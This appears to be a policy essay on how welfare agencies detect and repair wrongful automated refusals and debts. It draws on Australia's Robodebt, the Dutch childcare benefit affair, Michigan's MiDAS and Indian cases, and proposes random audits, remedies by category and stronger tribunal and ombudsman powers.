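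If exactly 10 per cent of cancellations are wrong, the agency will usually find between 28 and 52 errors in 400 visits. If it finds more than 52, it should stop cancelling on the basis of the software alone and restore support. If it finds fewer than 28, it can carry on. If it finds 28 to 52, it should visit another 400 households.

Much smaller samples are enough to detect very high error rates. In Haryana, 70 per cent of the pensioners whom officials had cut off were eligible. If officials had visited 20 of the people cut off, they would almost certainly have found at least six errors, enough to show that the error rate was above 10 per cent.

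The limit is less useful when an agency uses a proxy means test to choose new recipients, because every such test makes many errors and the money has to go to somebody. In that case, the agency should use the same visits to compare the test with another method, and switch if the other method misses fewer poor families. A rule that breaks the law is unacceptable at any error rate.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used an unlawful rule to calculate welfare debts for more than four years. It took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period each record covered, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$800 a fortnight for half a year and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. If the tax record covers the full year, she appears to have earned A$400 a fortnight while on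 benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she owes A$1,950, although she reported everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, staff examined the most suspicious mismatches by hand and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the figure themselves, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who led Australia's main review tribunal (Kyrou, 2024). If they didn't answer, the department claimed the money and added a 10 per cent fee. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required using actual fortnightly income.

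According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People who appealed to the tribunal often won. Between 2016 and 2022 its members questioned income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, held that averaging could not legally prove a debt. The department did not challenge his decision and did not tell the tribunal about it in later cases. In May 2018 an official advised against contesting another loss because a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so others with the same kind of debt could not cite them.

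Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that arrived each year, but it did not need to. If a clerk had recorded a one-word reason for each loss, "averaging" would have come up hundreds of times.

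Outside lawyers forced the government to act. The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action in November 2019, and the government stopped relying on averaging that month. It later repaid what it had collected. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and a public inquiry then uncovered documents showing what officials had known. That led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. The last payments should arrive by July 2028. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

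### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Australians won their appeals, but the scheme continued. In the Netherlands, the courts long upheld a harsh rule that let officials reclaim a parent's entire childcare benefit if she lacked a receipt or had slightly underpaid her own share. A mother who had received €12,000 and underpaid by €200 might owe the full €12,000. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to investigate.

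The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so an appeal could not help a parent who had made a small mistake. The National Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists kept pressing the issue. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

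The repair gave each recognised victim at least €30,000. A quick first test decided who could have the money at once, and a full assessment followed. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to the Dutch parliament, officials had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025. The quick test had missed 14,805 of them, about a third. Nearly 14,000 parents objected to the outcome of their full assessment, and 8,703 objections were still open. Courts had set the repair office 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them. The repair had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government expected to need up to €11.6 billion.

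Parents who had lost a home or a business could also claim further damages, which a committee assessed case by case. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, estimates that this route would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government has moved parents to routes that pay fixed sums for each kind of harm, and aims to finish by the end of 2027. The new routes can also be slow. After half a year, one had dealt with just over 500 parents, and about 75 had signed a settlement.

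The generous approach has also drawn criticism. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The ministry rejects this. Its mailing records show that the tax authority sent a letter, but not how the parent responded. The ministry refuses to repeat the assessments, so nobody can settle the dispute. If NRC is right, the minimum payments to those parents came to about €600 million, less than a tenth of what the repair had cost by the end of 2025.

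### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million software system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in benefit claims and sent people questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer opened. It treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the findings and that the system had added large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

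The agency first estimated that the system had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it reversed about 93 per cent. A random check of ten cases would have revealed the problem in the first month. Individual appeals did not reveal it because many of the accused learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the time to appeal had passed.

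Claimants sued in 2015, the year the automated findings ended. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money, which excluded most of them. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, more than the agency had wrongly taken from them. The judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

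| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Software averaged income | Officials reclaimed everything over small errors | Software treated silence as fraud |
| People affected | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised victims | Upwards of 40,000 |
| What early appeals did | Many succeeded, but the department ignored them | Courts upheld the rule | Many people missed the deadline |
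| When it stopped | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Last main payments | July 2028 (planned) | End of 2027 (target) | Early 2024 |

Each repair finished, or will finish, more than eight years after the wrong practice stopped. The agencies could have found most of the victims in their own files.

### From one reversal to everyone affected

For each refusal, an agency should store the rule, the record that triggered it and that record's date. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, a clerk can then list every other refusal with the same cause.

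Suppose a reviewer at the invented agency finds that a jobs register lists people who left work years ago, and that 12,000 refusals were based on it. Officers visit 100 of these households, chosen at random, over about three working days and find that 70 are eligible. The agency can then restore benefits to all 12,000 households at once and visit them later, or visit each one before paying. The visits take 16 months in either case, so the average household waits eight months for a visit. If the agency visits first, 8,400 eligible households lose about 65 million rupees in total, whereas if it pays first, 3,600 ineligible households receive about 28 million.

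If only 20 of the 100 households were eligible, paying all 12,000 would be hard to defend. The officers should look for a narrower category, such as entries more than two years old, and test it with another 100 visits.

Australia's second settlement shows how to sort people using the government's own records. People who repaid a debt that rested wholly on averaging can take A$1,750 without proving anything. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the claim harmed them. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, which could bring more money but requires evidence. People who corrected their income after a warning letter, and so never had an averaged debt, get nothing.

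The settlement's weakness is that people had to register. About 125,000 did, at most 29 per cent of the 433,000. One objector told the court that poor and marginalised people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because the 2021 settlement had paid them without registration. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, so it gains when people don't claim. An agency that knows whom it wronged and where to send the money should pay them without requiring them to register.

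### Making a ruling count beyond one case

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced Australia's previous tribunal in October 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). It must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law, and its president must tell ministers about errors that recur across cases. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions, which other members must take into account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, had recommended publishing tribunal decisions and creating a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle.

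Kyrou believes these powers would have stopped Robodebt in 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case. Publishing a ruling also does not make an agency apply it to other people, although they can cite it. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department recalculated a different set of old debts. In October the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

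A stricter rule would close both gaps. When a tribunal rejects a method, the agency would have 60 days to appeal to a court or apply the ruling to everyone whose case used that method. In the meantime, it would have to stop using the method to cancel support or collect debts. If it settled a case to avoid a ruling, it would have to publish the reason and the number of similar cases. The Ombudsman recommends a milder version, in which senior staff receive quarterly figures on reversals and settlements.

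Under the stricter rule, a single mistaken tribunal member could freeze a sound programme, and members did disagree about averaging. The rule could therefore apply only after a senior panel had confirmed the decision or after, say, ten members had reached the same conclusion. Robodebt would still have stopped years earlier under the ten-member condition.

### Repair in poorer states

Money and staff did not prevent the error in Australia, which had a tribunal, an ombudsman and lawyers who gave the right advice. Money did not ensure quick repairs in the Netherlands either, where the government spent billions and still fell behind because it assessed people one at a time. A state with few staff has even more reason to repair errors by category, because it could never finish individual assessments.

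Some poorer states already have the means to find such errors. Two years before the pandemic, Telangana set up its phone survey of farmers within a month and completed it in about two weeks. The same government could have phoned a thousand families whose ration cards it had cancelled. Haryana already searches its database for people who are entitled to a pension but have not applied, and it could use the same search to find those it had wrongly removed.

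Requiring people to apply for a remedy works as badly in India as in Australia. After the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to re-verify its cancelled ration cards, people applied for only about a quarter of them. Some of the other cards were duplicates, and some Australians may have thought A$1,000 was not worth applying for. Even so, both governments left many people out by requiring them to apply.

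If a private company's software produced the refusals and the agency kept only the word "ineligible", clerks cannot search for the cause. Before buying such a system, the agency should make access to its logs a condition of the contract. For older decisions, it can rerun the match and see which refusals it can no longer justify.

Money is a harder obstacle. At 960 rupees a month per family, restoring support to all 78,000 people the invented agency wrongly refused would raise its yearly spending by 39 per cent until it removed ineligible recipients. A government that cannot pay everything should restart current support first, because families need food this month more than compensation for last year. It could then pay arrears as a fixed sum. Three months' support for each family would cost about 225 million rupees, a tenth of the agency's yearly spending on benefits, and the agency could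 spread that over two or three years. The fixed sum would be too little for people who went without for years, so they should be able to ask for more if they can show how long they waited.

### Ombudsmen and group lawsuits

Governments rarely start such repairs without outside pressure. An ombudsman costs little, can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and can obtain documents that a refused applicant cannot. Kenya's Ombudsman made the health insurance authority release the list of traits in its formula. But an ombudsman depends on what the agency hands over. Robodebt's public inquiry found that officials had used deception to influence the Australian Ombudsman's report on the scheme. It recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of every contact with the agency under investigation.

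A group lawsuit can win one ruling for everyone affected, but somebody has to pay for it. In Australia, a commercial funder backed the challenge that reopened the first settlement, and the court awarded the funder A$35 million from the compensation. The lawyers received up to another A$13.5 million. Commercial funders would not back a suit over rice rations, so poorer countries rely on charities and on laws that let charities sue on others' behalf. Those suits can be slow, as the cases over Telangana's ration cards and South Africa's relief grant have been.

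Judges could speed up these cases by ordering a random check of refusals at the start. Lawyers in South Africa can argue for years about how many refusals are wrong, while visitors whom both sides accept could measure the error rate in a few weeks. If it exceeded the limit, the court could order repair by category and set a date. Fines are a weak way to enforce such a date. The Council of State concluded in June 2026 that penalty payments no longer made the Dutch repair office decide on time. A court could instead order that support restart for everyone in the category if the agency misses the date, and continue until an officer has checked each case.
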